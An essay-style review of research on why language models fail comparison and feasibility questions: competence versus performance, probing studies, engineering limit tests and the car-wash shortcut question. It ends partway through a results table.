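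For comparison questions, the argument applies only when the model has the facts it needs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers about the Ajay River and the salt flat fit the view, because the model had the latitudes whichever place the question named first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contradictory answers about the two Indian films do not fit it, because the model lacked a release date, which a general procedure for comparing dates would not have supplied.

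## The view that the model knows the answer but does not use what it knows

Most of the models that failed the Alice puzzle passed control questions on the skills it requires. That result fits the view that they had no general procedure, but it also fits a second view, that a model often has the knowledge to answer correctly but something about the test keeps the model from using it. If the second view is right, a wrong answer to a comparison question is weak evidence that the model can't make the comparison.

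### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in the 1960s, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied it to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. For example, someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows that the past tense of "swim" is "swam".

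Firestone takes his main examples from infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists stage a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, babies stare at it for longer than at an object resting on a surface. They seem to know about falling and to lack only control of their hands. The same approach can confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

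Whether a language model "knows" anything is disputed, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define the terms without that word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They describe three things that can make a competent model fail:

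- The task may demand something besides the ability under test, such as a judgement about grammar in a test of whether the model tracks grammar.
- The model may have too little computation available before it answers. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it chooses a word. When asked whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big in a sentence about home-made lamps, it favoured the wrong answer after a few repetitions and the right one after more.
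- A second mechanism may interfere with the one that would give the right answer.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of added demands on 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one test they compared the probabilities that a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In another they showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatically correct, 1 or 2. The models generally did better on the first test. They measured the difference in log odds, where p₁ is the accuracy on the less demanding test and p₂ the accuracy on the more demanding one:

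demand gap = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Accuracies of 90% and 60%, for example, give a gap of about 1.8. The gap tended to shrink as models got larger in all four kinds of task they tried, but the trend was not statistically significant for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one such puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to give the price of the coat. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer ($3) to the correct one ($1.50) even when they only had to choose between the two, so removing a demand doesn't always uncover a hidden ability.

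The grammar test's question, "Which of these two sentences is more correct?", is itself a comparison question. When Hu and Frank used probabilities instead, they did the comparing themselves. That is fair in a test of grammar, because comparing is an added demand there, but a test of comparison can't remove it without removing the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question, so a researcher who wants to excuse a failed comparison has to identify a demand other than the comparing.

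The distinction applies to successes too. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, points out that a model can score well by using shallow cues. Qwen's false rule about decimals, for example, gives the right answer for some pairs. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches the distinction as a guard against both crediting models with human-like abilities too readily and denying them an ability because they show it in an unfamiliar way or fall short of a standard that people don't meet either.

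### Numbers in two notations

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, by Fengting Yuchi, Li Du and Jason Eisner, provides the most direct evidence that models have knowledge about comparisons that they don't use. They asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", with one number in scientific notation and the other in ordinary notation. The models they tested made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

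To find out what a model's internal state contained, they gave it the question and recorded its activity at the last token, before it wrote anything. This activity is a long list of numbers, h. They then trained a probe to estimate the probability that the first number, a, was larger than the second, b:

P(a > b) = σ(w · h + k), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight from w, adds the results and a constant k, and converts the total to a probability. Training on 8,000 pairs with known answers set the weights, and the researchers used another 1,600 pairs for the final test. To test the model's own answers, they put a single solved example in the prompt and did no training. They later fine-tuned each model on the 8,000 pairs, with and without an extra term described below. The accuracies were as follows:

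| Model | In words | Probe | In words, fine-tuned | In words, fine-tuned with probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
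| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |

Llama-2 and Mistral scored about 50% because they nearly always named the second number, whatever the values were. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama-2's answers switched position too, because it was copying the position of the example's answer. Mistral did this to a lesser extent. (It is unclear which order the main test used, because the example's answer comes second in the paper's discussion but first in the printed example.) With up to five examples whose answers alternated in position, both models stopped favoring the second number. All the small models improved, but they stayed near chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other.

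Larger models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which answers without long reasoning, scored 94.2% with one example, and its smaller version scored 92.1%. Their errors were mainly on close pairs. The researchers couldn't probe either model because OpenAI doesn't release their internals.

The probe had much more data to learn from than the model did, with 8,000 labelled pairs against a single example. After fine-tuning on the same pairs, the seven models' stated answers averaged 91.6% accuracy, against 96.4% for the probes. This reduced the gap from 39 points to 5, and Llama-3.1's answers became slightly more accurate than its probe. But fine-tuning changes the model, so it may have taught the models either to make the comparison or to report one they were already making.

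The extra term was meant to separate these possibilities. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the model's loss on its written answers, L_words. Yuchi and colleagues added the loss of a probe attached near the end of the network:

L = L_words + 0.02 × L_probe

The extra term rewards the model for making the comparison easier to read from its internal state. Average accuracy in words rose by another 3.2 points. The term removed more than two-thirds of the remaining errors in Mistral and the two Qwen-based models, but Llama-3.1 became slightly less accurate. The researchers conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. The result is some evidence for that, but it doesn't quite fit the idea that the models already had adequate knowledge and didn't use it.

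Another finding may explain why good information late in the network doesn't help. A model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Mistral-7B), and probes could read the comparison well only after several of them. Yet models tended to answer more accurately in words when probes worked better on their first three layers, where probes still worked rather poorly. Yuchi and colleagues suspect that accurate representations of the comparison form too late for the rest of the computation to use them.

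### What a probe can establish

The main objection to this evidence is that a probe finds information without showing that the model uses it. Yuchi and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. Millière cites an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased particular kinds of information, such as parts of speech, from a model's internal activity. Erasing information that a probe could read accurately did not always have a large effect on how the model did its task.

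A natural way to test this view is to change the model's internal state and see whether its answer changes. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completing sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". They copied part of the model's internal activity from that sentence into a run with 3 and 10, and the model then answered 3. The copied activity evidently carried the information that the *first* number was larger, rather than the number 60.

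By copying smaller and smaller parts, Hindupur and colleagues traced how the model makes the comparison. It represents the size of each number along one direction in its internal state. One component then copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where the two add up:

x = v₁f₁(a) + v₂f₂(b)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, and f₁ and f₂ turn each number into an amount along its direction. Some neurons compare the numbers within limited ranges, and later neurons combine these partial comparisons into one signal for which position holds the larger number. Moving the state within the plane of v₁ and v₂, two dimensions out of 3,584, changed the model's answers predictably. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), researchers found something similar for sums. They replaced a model's internal state for one number in an addition with its state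 for 9999 and measured how much the answer changed.

These experiments show that a model can use its internal representation of a number's size. But Hindupur and colleagues studied pairs of two-digit numbers in ordinary notation, which models of this size usually compare correctly. Nobody has yet shown that a model which wrongly compares 5.7 × 10² with 580 represents the correct comparison internally but does not use it. To show this, researchers would need to make the same kind of change on pairs the model gets wrong.

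The trained probe may also compute part of the answer itself. Millière describes a check for this by Hewitt and Liang (2019), who trained the same kind of probe on shuffled labels, which it could learn only by memorising. They compared its accuracy on the real and shuffled labels and called the difference selectivity. Yuchi and colleagues report no such control, but memorisation is unlikely to explain their result because their probe is simple and was tested on pairs it hadn't seen.

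A more specific problem with comparison questions is that a probe can make a comparison the model hasn't made, because a weighted sum can subtract. If the internal state contains the size of each number separately, the probe can give one a positive weight and the other a negative weight, and the sign of the result is the answer. The Qwen experiment provides an example. In the plane of v₁ and v₂, a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest, but the neurons that make the comparison come later. A probe trained on that plane would find the answer before the model had computed it.

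Yuchi and colleagues have a partial reply. They also trained probes to estimate the size of each number and compared the two estimates. This worked badly when the numbers were close, but in four of the seven models a probe trained directly on the comparison did much better. They infer that these four models compare the numbers internally. They may be right, but a probe trained to separate "larger" from "smaller" can be more accurate on close numbers than two probes trained to estimate size, even when both methods use the same information.

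*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* is a small study that does not use a trained probe. It tested Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT on questions of the form "Is a > b?" With decimals of different lengths, the model answered "yes" whenever that was correct, but also in 85% of the cases where the correct answer was "no", so it was right only 58% of the time. The author then read a yes-or-no answer from each layer, using the direction that the model's output stage uses to separate "Yes" from "No". On numbers in general, this reading was right 80–90% of the time shortly before the last layer. For decimals, it fell back to near chance at the last layer.

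Replacing the last layer's contribution with the previous layer's improved the answers, and so did silencing 50 of the 9,216 neurons in that layer. This is close to the view's prediction that the model has usable information about which number is larger, but a late shift towards "yes" overrides it. The study covers only one very small model, though, and the author describes it as about 15 hours of research.

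In other failures, the model has no correct answer inside it to report. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on sums of two numbers that the models had to recall. When the answer was wrong, researchers could still recover both numbers from the internal state, but the correct sum was essentially absent, so the models had found the numbers but not combined them. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used probes to find mistakes before a model wrote anything. While solving school-style maths problems, the model wrongly represented some quantities as ready to calculate, and then tried to calculate them.

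Probes do better than models' written answers on tasks without numbers, too. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorted requests to an assistant by whether they needed outside information, processing or an action such as a booking. Probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, and the models did substantially worse when they answered in words. On requests with misleading wording, probes also beat classifiers that saw only the text by about 20 points, so they weren't just picking up keywords. But here too the probes had 1,600 labelled examples, while the models had four. The labels followed the researchers' own conventions (a request to find a hotel doesn't count as an action, even if the user may book one later), and some of the gap may exist because the models hadn't learned them.

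### Loads beyond the limit

*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, October 2026) tested whether models have knowledge they don't use, without looking inside them. The test used 4,860 calls to 12 models, including some of the strongest available. The underlying question is like the one about a 23.4 kg suitcase and a 23 kg allowance, except that the model has to calculate the allowance and nobody tells it to check.

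In the beam problems, a steel beam carries a load that rises to a stated multiple of a reference load and is then removed. Beyond a certain multiple, the collapse factor, the beam can't carry the load at all. The model has to work out four quantities. Three don't depend on the stated load, but the fourth, the bending moment left in the beam after unloading, exists only if the beam survives. The reply ends with a single label, "solved" or "cannot solve". A second set of problems concerns turbine disks that burst above a certain speed. Yang and Wang set each load or speed d at a chosen distance from the limit c:

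m = d/c − 1

A design with a positive m is impossible. In one problem the stated load factor is 2.211 and the collapse factor is about 1.701, so m is 0.30, meaning the stated load is 30% too high.

Separate questions asked only for the limit. A model passed one of these if its error was less than half the distance between the stated value and the limit, so that its calculation was precise enough to tell which was larger. The main results were as follows:

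| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Possible designs wrongly rejected (of 38) | Limit questions passed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
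| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

The first three models rarely failed. In a further set with margins as small as 0.01%, they missed one impossible design between them. GPT-6-Luna's 19 rejected beams are less impressive because it also rejected nearly half of the possible designs. Gemini 4 Argon scored low on beams mostly because it returned no answer for 15 of the impossible ones. It accepted only two.

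Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are the clearest cases of the failure. They accepted beams loaded 10% or 30% above the collapse load. Their typical error in calculating that load was at most 0.014%, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain why they accepted the beams.

The three models accepted 74 impossible designs. In 27 of these replies, all from the two Opus models, the model wrote that the load or speed exceeded the limit, or gave a limit below the stated value, and still ended with "solved". In another 29, the model worked on an altered problem that had a solution, for example by assuming a stronger beam at the middle support. The other 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit. Yang and Wang sorted the replies with a mechanical rule. No person checked the sorting, but a model from another company, which hadn't seen the rule's labels, agreed with the rule on 83 of a sample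 of 94.

Only the 27 replies are direct evidence of a comparison that the model made and didn't use. They look like faulty reporting, one of the three kinds of error. The errors on the altered problems could be misreadings, partly because the original text didn't state the assumption about the middle support. When Yang and Wang stated it and said the figures were exact, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 impossible beams. In 13 of those 15 replies, it acknowledged that the design was impossible.

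The strongest result comes from 40 new beams and 40 new disks. Opus 5 had to answer some questions in full and, for others, say only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. In full answers, it accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs, even with an instruction to decline if any quantity had no valid value. When asked only about feasibility, it rejected all 40, including designs just 0.03% beyond the limit, and accepted every possible design. Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested only on the beams, rejected all 20 impossible ones when asked only about feasibility, including every one it had accepted in full answers.

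The criterion (c) from signal detection theory describes this change well. If we treat rejection as the signal and apply the same half-response correction as before, c fell from about 1.2 in Opus 5's full answers, a strong lean towards acceptance, to 0 under the feasibility question, which means no lean either way. Sensitivity also rose, but its value is imprecise because there were no false alarms.

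Gemini's results are harder to interpret. None of its accepted full answers in this experiment included the limit, so it may never have compared the load with the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini similarly overlooked a missing synchronisation instruction until a hint pointed to it. A model that can make a comparison but doesn't start it has a different problem from one that makes the comparison and then contradicts it. Yang and Wang point out that a separate question can't show what a model noticed while writing a full answer.

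They also tested whether Opus 5 accepts designs it has recognised as impossible because rejecting them would discard correct answers. A single "cannot solve" label discards three correct answers along with the invalid one. Giving each quantity its own label raised rejections on the original beams from 3 to 14 of 20, but rewording the rule for declining had already raised them to 10, and on new disks the separate labels made rejection less frequent. Opus 5 also rejected 18 of 20 impossible designs when three correct answers were at stake and 14 of 20 when none were, though it should have rejected fewer with three at stake if it were protecting correct answers. Access to Python made no clear difference, even though in 22 of 28 accepted cases Opus 5's own code had printed a limit below the stated value.

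Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked for such contradictions inside seven open models. They used 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 variants made unsolvable by a missing or contradictory condition. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable, and a second to predict whether the model's reply would treat it as solvable. In most of the models, adding a warning to the prompt that a problem might be unsolvable changed the second probe's prediction much more often than the first's. For Gemma-4-31B, only the second probe's prediction changed in 34.6% of cases, and only the first's changed in 6.6%.

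This suggests that the warning mainly affects what the model reports. But given one solvable and one unsolvable problem, the solvability probe would rank them correctly only 66% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, so these models' knowledge was often weak to begin with. The second probe's prediction was also easier, because the researchers recorded the internal activity while the model was writing the reply that the probe had to predict.

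### Whether unused knowledge is itself a limit

A critic can accept all these results and still deny that they excuse the models' errors. The point of knowing which number is larger is to be able to answer when someone asks. If a model can't use what it knows to answer a plain question, that is a limit, and perhaps the only one that matters to the person asking.

Millière and Rathkopf would reply that the cause of a failure still matters. They cite small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues (2022) found that such a network can develop a general method while memorised answers still interfere with it. Its accuracy on new sums improves once training removes the memorised answers. A test before that point would correctly show that the network performs badly, but not that it already contains a working method.

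The cause of these failures also affects how to fix them. Sandoval found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly every time in a chat format and correctly every time in a plain question format. Opus 5 went from accepting half of the impossible designs to rejecting all of them when the question changed. Neither model learned anything in between, so both must already have had the capacity to answer correctly. A model without that capacity would need more training or outside help.

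That reply is weaker for comparisons between numbers written in two notations, where the improvement in the model's verbal answers came mostly from fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, but set no precise limit on how much help those conditions may include. If they can include 8,000 worked examples, a model could qualify as competent at almost anything it can learn. The less a researcher has to change to get the right answer, the stronger the case that the model could already make the comparison. By that standard, the engineering results are much better evidence than the probes.

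They are of limited help to anyone relying on the model, because a person has to think the design might be impossible before asking whether it is feasible. Yang and Wang suggest that software could put the question to the model automatically before accepting a full answer, but they want tests of how many accepted errors this would catch and how many sound designs it would reject.

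## The view that the model takes a shortcut when it could reason

When a model has the facts for a correct answer and still gives a wrong one, one possible explanation is that it took a shortcut, relying on a surface cue such as fame or order of mention instead of the relevant facts. On this view, the model can also reason soundly, for example by recalling the lengths of two rivers and comparing them. The cues often lead to the same answer as this reasoning, and the model errs when it relies on a cue that doesn't. The view therefore implies not only that knowledge went unused but also that the errors follow the cues, so someone who knew only the cues could predict many of them.

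### Rivers, peppers and stadiums

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The questions covered ten attributes from Wikidata, a public database of facts: river length, building height, mountain elevation, city population, country population, stadium capacity, university enrolment, the atomic number of elements, pepper hotness and people's social media followings. The study paired each item with one partner from the lower half of its ranking and one from the upper half, which produced both close and easy comparisons.

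Each pair had twelve prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, each with the two names in both orders. The instructions asked for the name only, so the models had no room for working. Separately, the researchers asked for each number in three wordings and kept the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. They tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and calculated three scores:

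- Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparison answers that are correct.
- Numerical accuracy is the share of comparisons that the model's own two numbers would get right.
- Internal consistency is the share of comparison answers that agree with the model's own numbers.

Suppose a model gives the Danube's length as 2,800 km and the Nile's as 6,600 km but names the Danube as the longer river. Its comparison is wrong and inconsistent with its own numbers, which rank the two rivers correctly.

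Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy throughout, and the smallest models' comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger models compared more accurately, but better numerical knowledge did not always explain the difference. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but compared less accurately.

The scoring probably exaggerates this gap, because it gave the numerical answers two advantages that the comparison answers didn't have. When a reply contained several numbers, the software kept the one closest to the truth, and the researchers could also choose from three attempts at each number.

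### Fame, order and word association

Lehmann and colleagues looked at three cues: fame, order and word association. They measured fame by page views and order by which name came first. For word association, they checked whether a name lay closer to words like "longest" or to words like "shortest" in a standard set of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses near each other.

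These cues are often right, which makes them hard to tell apart from knowledge. The more famous country has the larger population in 68% of the pairs. (Among chemical elements, the more famous one has the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the best known.) The researchers therefore built a balanced subset. For each question they recorded whether the larger item was the more famous one, whether it came first, whether word association favoured it, and whether the model's own numbers ranked the pair correctly. That gives 16 combinations, and they drew the same number of questions from each, so that none of the four factors could borrow credit from another. They then calculated a risk ratio for each factor:

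RR = P(correct | factor present) / P(correct | factor absent)

Qwen3-1.7B had a risk ratio of almost 2 for order. A model with 50% accuracy overall would have a ratio of 2 if it were right 67% of the time when the larger item was in its favoured position and 33% of the time otherwise.

Order was the strongest of the three surface cues in every model, and in most of the small and medium models it mattered more than the model's own numbers. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The ratio for the model's own numbers reached about 1.5 in the largest models. Comparing these ratios between models can mislead, because a ten-point rise gives a ratio of 1.25 when it starts from 40% but only 1.13 when it starts from 80%.

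The researchers also trained a simple statistical predictor of which item a model would name. Its inputs were which item was more famous and which was more strongly associated with large size, and it could also learn a general preference for the first or second name. It predicted the smallest models' answers better than those models' own numbers did, but for the larger models the numbers were more accurate.

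However, the predictor was only 59% to 70% accurate on average, depending on the model, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Lehmann and colleagues add that few answers disagreed with both the predictor and the numbers, and they conclude that the two together explain most answers. But random answers would agree with at least one of two unrelated predictions three-quarters of the time, so this is weak support.

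A follow-up that reversed the order of the names is more convincing. It used questions on which the model's answer, its numbers and the predictor had all agreed. After the reversal, small and medium models often switched to the other item, while larger ones such as OLMo2-32B kept roughly four-fifths of their answers.

### Choosing a strategy or adding up evidence

Lehmann and colleagues then looked at cases where a model's remembered numbers and the cues favored different answers, and compared those where it followed the numbers with those where it followed the cues. In the largest models, the two remembered values tended to be further apart when the model followed them than when it followed the cues, by about 0.79 standard deviations. In the smallest models, the difference was about 0.04. The large models also followed the cues more often when their numbers were inaccurate or changed with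 the wording of the question. The researchers infer that large models choose sensibly between the two strategies, and that this explains their advantage better than superior knowledge does.

That may be right, but a model could produce the same pattern without choosing anything. Suppose it always adds up whatever evidence it has:

ln[P(first) / P(second)] = b + w₁N + w₂F + w₃A

Here N is the difference between the two remembered values, F is the difference in fame, A is the difference in word association, and b is a preference for one position. If w₁, the weight on N, is large, N largely determines the answer when the values are far apart, and the other terms decide it when the values are close. The model would then appear to switch strategies even though it computes the same sum every time. On this account, larger models differ only in giving N more weight.

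A chain of thought looks more like a real change of procedure. The Qwen3 models gained 5 to 9 points in pairwise accuracy, and about as much in consistency, with thinking switched on. All three surface cues became negligible for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, although order still mattered for the smallest.

Consistency still fell well short of 100%. In some of the written workings, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. In others, it recalled different numbers from one question to the next. When asked for the heights directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and the Grand Colombier at 1,686. When asked which was lower, it recalled about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly named Mount Davis, whose real height is 979 metres. That answer counts as inconsistent, even though the model reached it by comparing recalled heights.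 Some of the inconsistency in the main experiment may also come from unstable recall rather than shortcuts.

### The walk to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user posted the best-known example of a shortcut since the 9.11 question. He wrote that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Although the question involves a choice between two options rather than a comparison of two inputs, it sets an obvious cue, the short distance, against a fact that every model presumably knows.

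In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question and required each to pick "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 42 wrongly chose to walk. Over ten attempts each, 33 models were never right, 15 were sometimes right, and 5 were always right: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and, more surprisingly, the small and older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, close to the 71.5% of 10,000 people who chose to drive.

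A correct answer wasn't always based on the fact that the car had to be at the wash. Perplexity's Sonar once recommended driving, arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Conversely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still recommended walking.

Models also often fail on similar questions with different wording. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight Claude and GPT models questions such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street, or whether to walk or sail to a dock that repairs boats. Accuracy on questions of this type averaged 40%, though there were only five of them, and GPT-4o got none right.

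### Testing the pull of the distance

The usual explanation is that the short distance, which models strongly associate with walking, is more salient than the unstated need to bring the car. Wu, Xue and colleagues tested this idea more widely in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), using a benchmark of 1,145 tasks. Each task is impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, but includes numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in under 30%. Models failed more often as the number of irrelevant figures in a task increased.

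These rates don't show how common the error is in ordinary use, because the researchers kept tasks that a strong model had failed. They also argue that the models already had the necessary knowledge. When they removed the misleading context and asked only about the physical fact, four models recovered in over 90% of the retested cases. But the retest covered only cases in which the model had noticed the problem and complied anyway, which DeepSeek-R1 did on 16.1% of the tasks. The retest left out another 59.7%, which DeepSeek-R1 carried out without any sign of noticing the problem.

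Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested the effect of distance directly. They took seven open models and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as an immediate answer, with no working:

s(d) = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. They varied the distance d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring a car. If a model treats the car as a requirement, its score for the car wash should be negative at every distance and shouldn't depend on d. Instead, in all seven models, the car-wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score, only from a lower starting point:

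s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

The shift δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. For Qwen3-32B at 10 metres, the score was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. The purpose of the trip made the model favour walking less, but it still favoured walking by odds of more than 100 to 1. For the car wash trip, it first preferred driving at 2 kilometres.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven to prefer driving at 100 metres. Its score also fell with distance, but it had only a slight preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away (0.9), so a modest shift was enough to change its answer to "drive". It gave the right answer without treating the car as a requirement. In Wunderlich's test, which also asked for a reason, it chose to drive only once in ten attempts.

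These results are more consistent with a model that adds up evidence than with one that chooses between two procedures. The purpose of the trip and the distance both influence the answer, and the stronger influence determines it. The results cover only immediate answers, though, and a model that writes out its reasoning may behave differently.

Li and colleagues also wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the cue in 19 scenarios. Average accuracy across 14 models rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened. This fits the salience explanation, but the rise could partly have another cause. In the weak version of the car-wash question, the car wash is about two miles away. Most people would drive that far whatever the errand, so a model could answer correctly without taking the car into account.

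### Prompts that help, and when they stop helping

If a model can reason its way to the correct answer, the right instructions might get it to do so. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question, with a distance of 100 metres, under six sets of instructions. The most effective single addition to the instructions was STAR, a scheme for answering job-interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result.

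| Instructions | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, with STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, with STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, with background notes | 20 of 20 |

The facts about the user included that she was at home with her car parked in the driveway, but stating where the car was helped much less than making the model write down what the trip was for. In all 17 successful STAR answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. Once the text contains a goal about the car, "drive" is a much more likely continuation.

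Claude Sonnet 4.5 also usually corrected a wrong answer when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. In the conditions without STAR, it did so at least 95% of the time. Because the question nearly states the answer, this shows that the model could follow the point once prompted, but doesn't show that it would have found it unaided.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up study, used Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model now answered correctly in all 100 trials. But when the same scheme was included in a prompt of more than 60 lines from a commercial interview-coaching product, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The longer prompt included instructions to "lead with specifics" and to keep most answers to 30–60 words. Jo argues that these instructions made the model answer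 before reasoning. In a separate trial, the model began its reply with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps and ended by telling the user to drive.

That reply clearly shows an answer coming too early, but it wasn't typical. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned at any point that the car had to be there. The long prompt seems to have kept the model from working out the requirement at all, perhaps because of the word limit or because the prompt cast the model as a job candidate. The follow-up also included no trials of Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so the newer model, rather than STAR, may account for some of the perfect score with the short prompt.

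All such repairs are also hard to judge, because a prompt that makes a model say "drive" more often will raise its score on the car-wash question even if the model hasn't thought about the car. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit reverses the right answer. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the need for the less convenient option. A model that understands the requirement should take that option for the couch but not for the lamp. The rates at which a model takes the less convenient option when it is needed and when it isn't work like the hit rate and false-alarm rate of signal detection theory.

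Three kinds of instruction were tested on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably widened the gap between the two rates. Breaking down the goal helped DeepSeek-R1 by about 4 points. Listing the conditions hardly changed GPT-5.4's answers when the requirement applied, but it made the model act as if the requirement applied when it didn't about 5 points more often.

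This doesn't quite contradict the first STAR result. The required format put the chosen option on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason before it replies would have chosen an answer before following the instruction. Jo found the same fault in the long prompt. The format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B, which does reason first, became slightly worse when told to break down the goal.

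### Later models

By May 2026 the results on the original question were mixed. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks ran a version with a distance of 100 feet 51 times in consumer chat apps, and 21 of the replies were plain failures. With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed in exactly the same words. With thinking on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 passed when left to decide how much to think, while Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes. DeepSeek R1 failed in April but passed in May. Mistral's new default model did worse than the one it replaced.

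Each setting had only one run, and Wunderlich had already found that single runs are unreliable, because Sonar was right on its first attempt and wrong on the next ten. Developers may also have trained newer models on text that discusses the question, which was famous by then.

The pairs by Li and colleagues are a better guide because they cover many scenarios and the researchers sampled each model seven times in July 2026. The last column of the table covers the 16 scenarios in which some object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash.

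| Model | Acts on the requirement when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't apply | When an object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|
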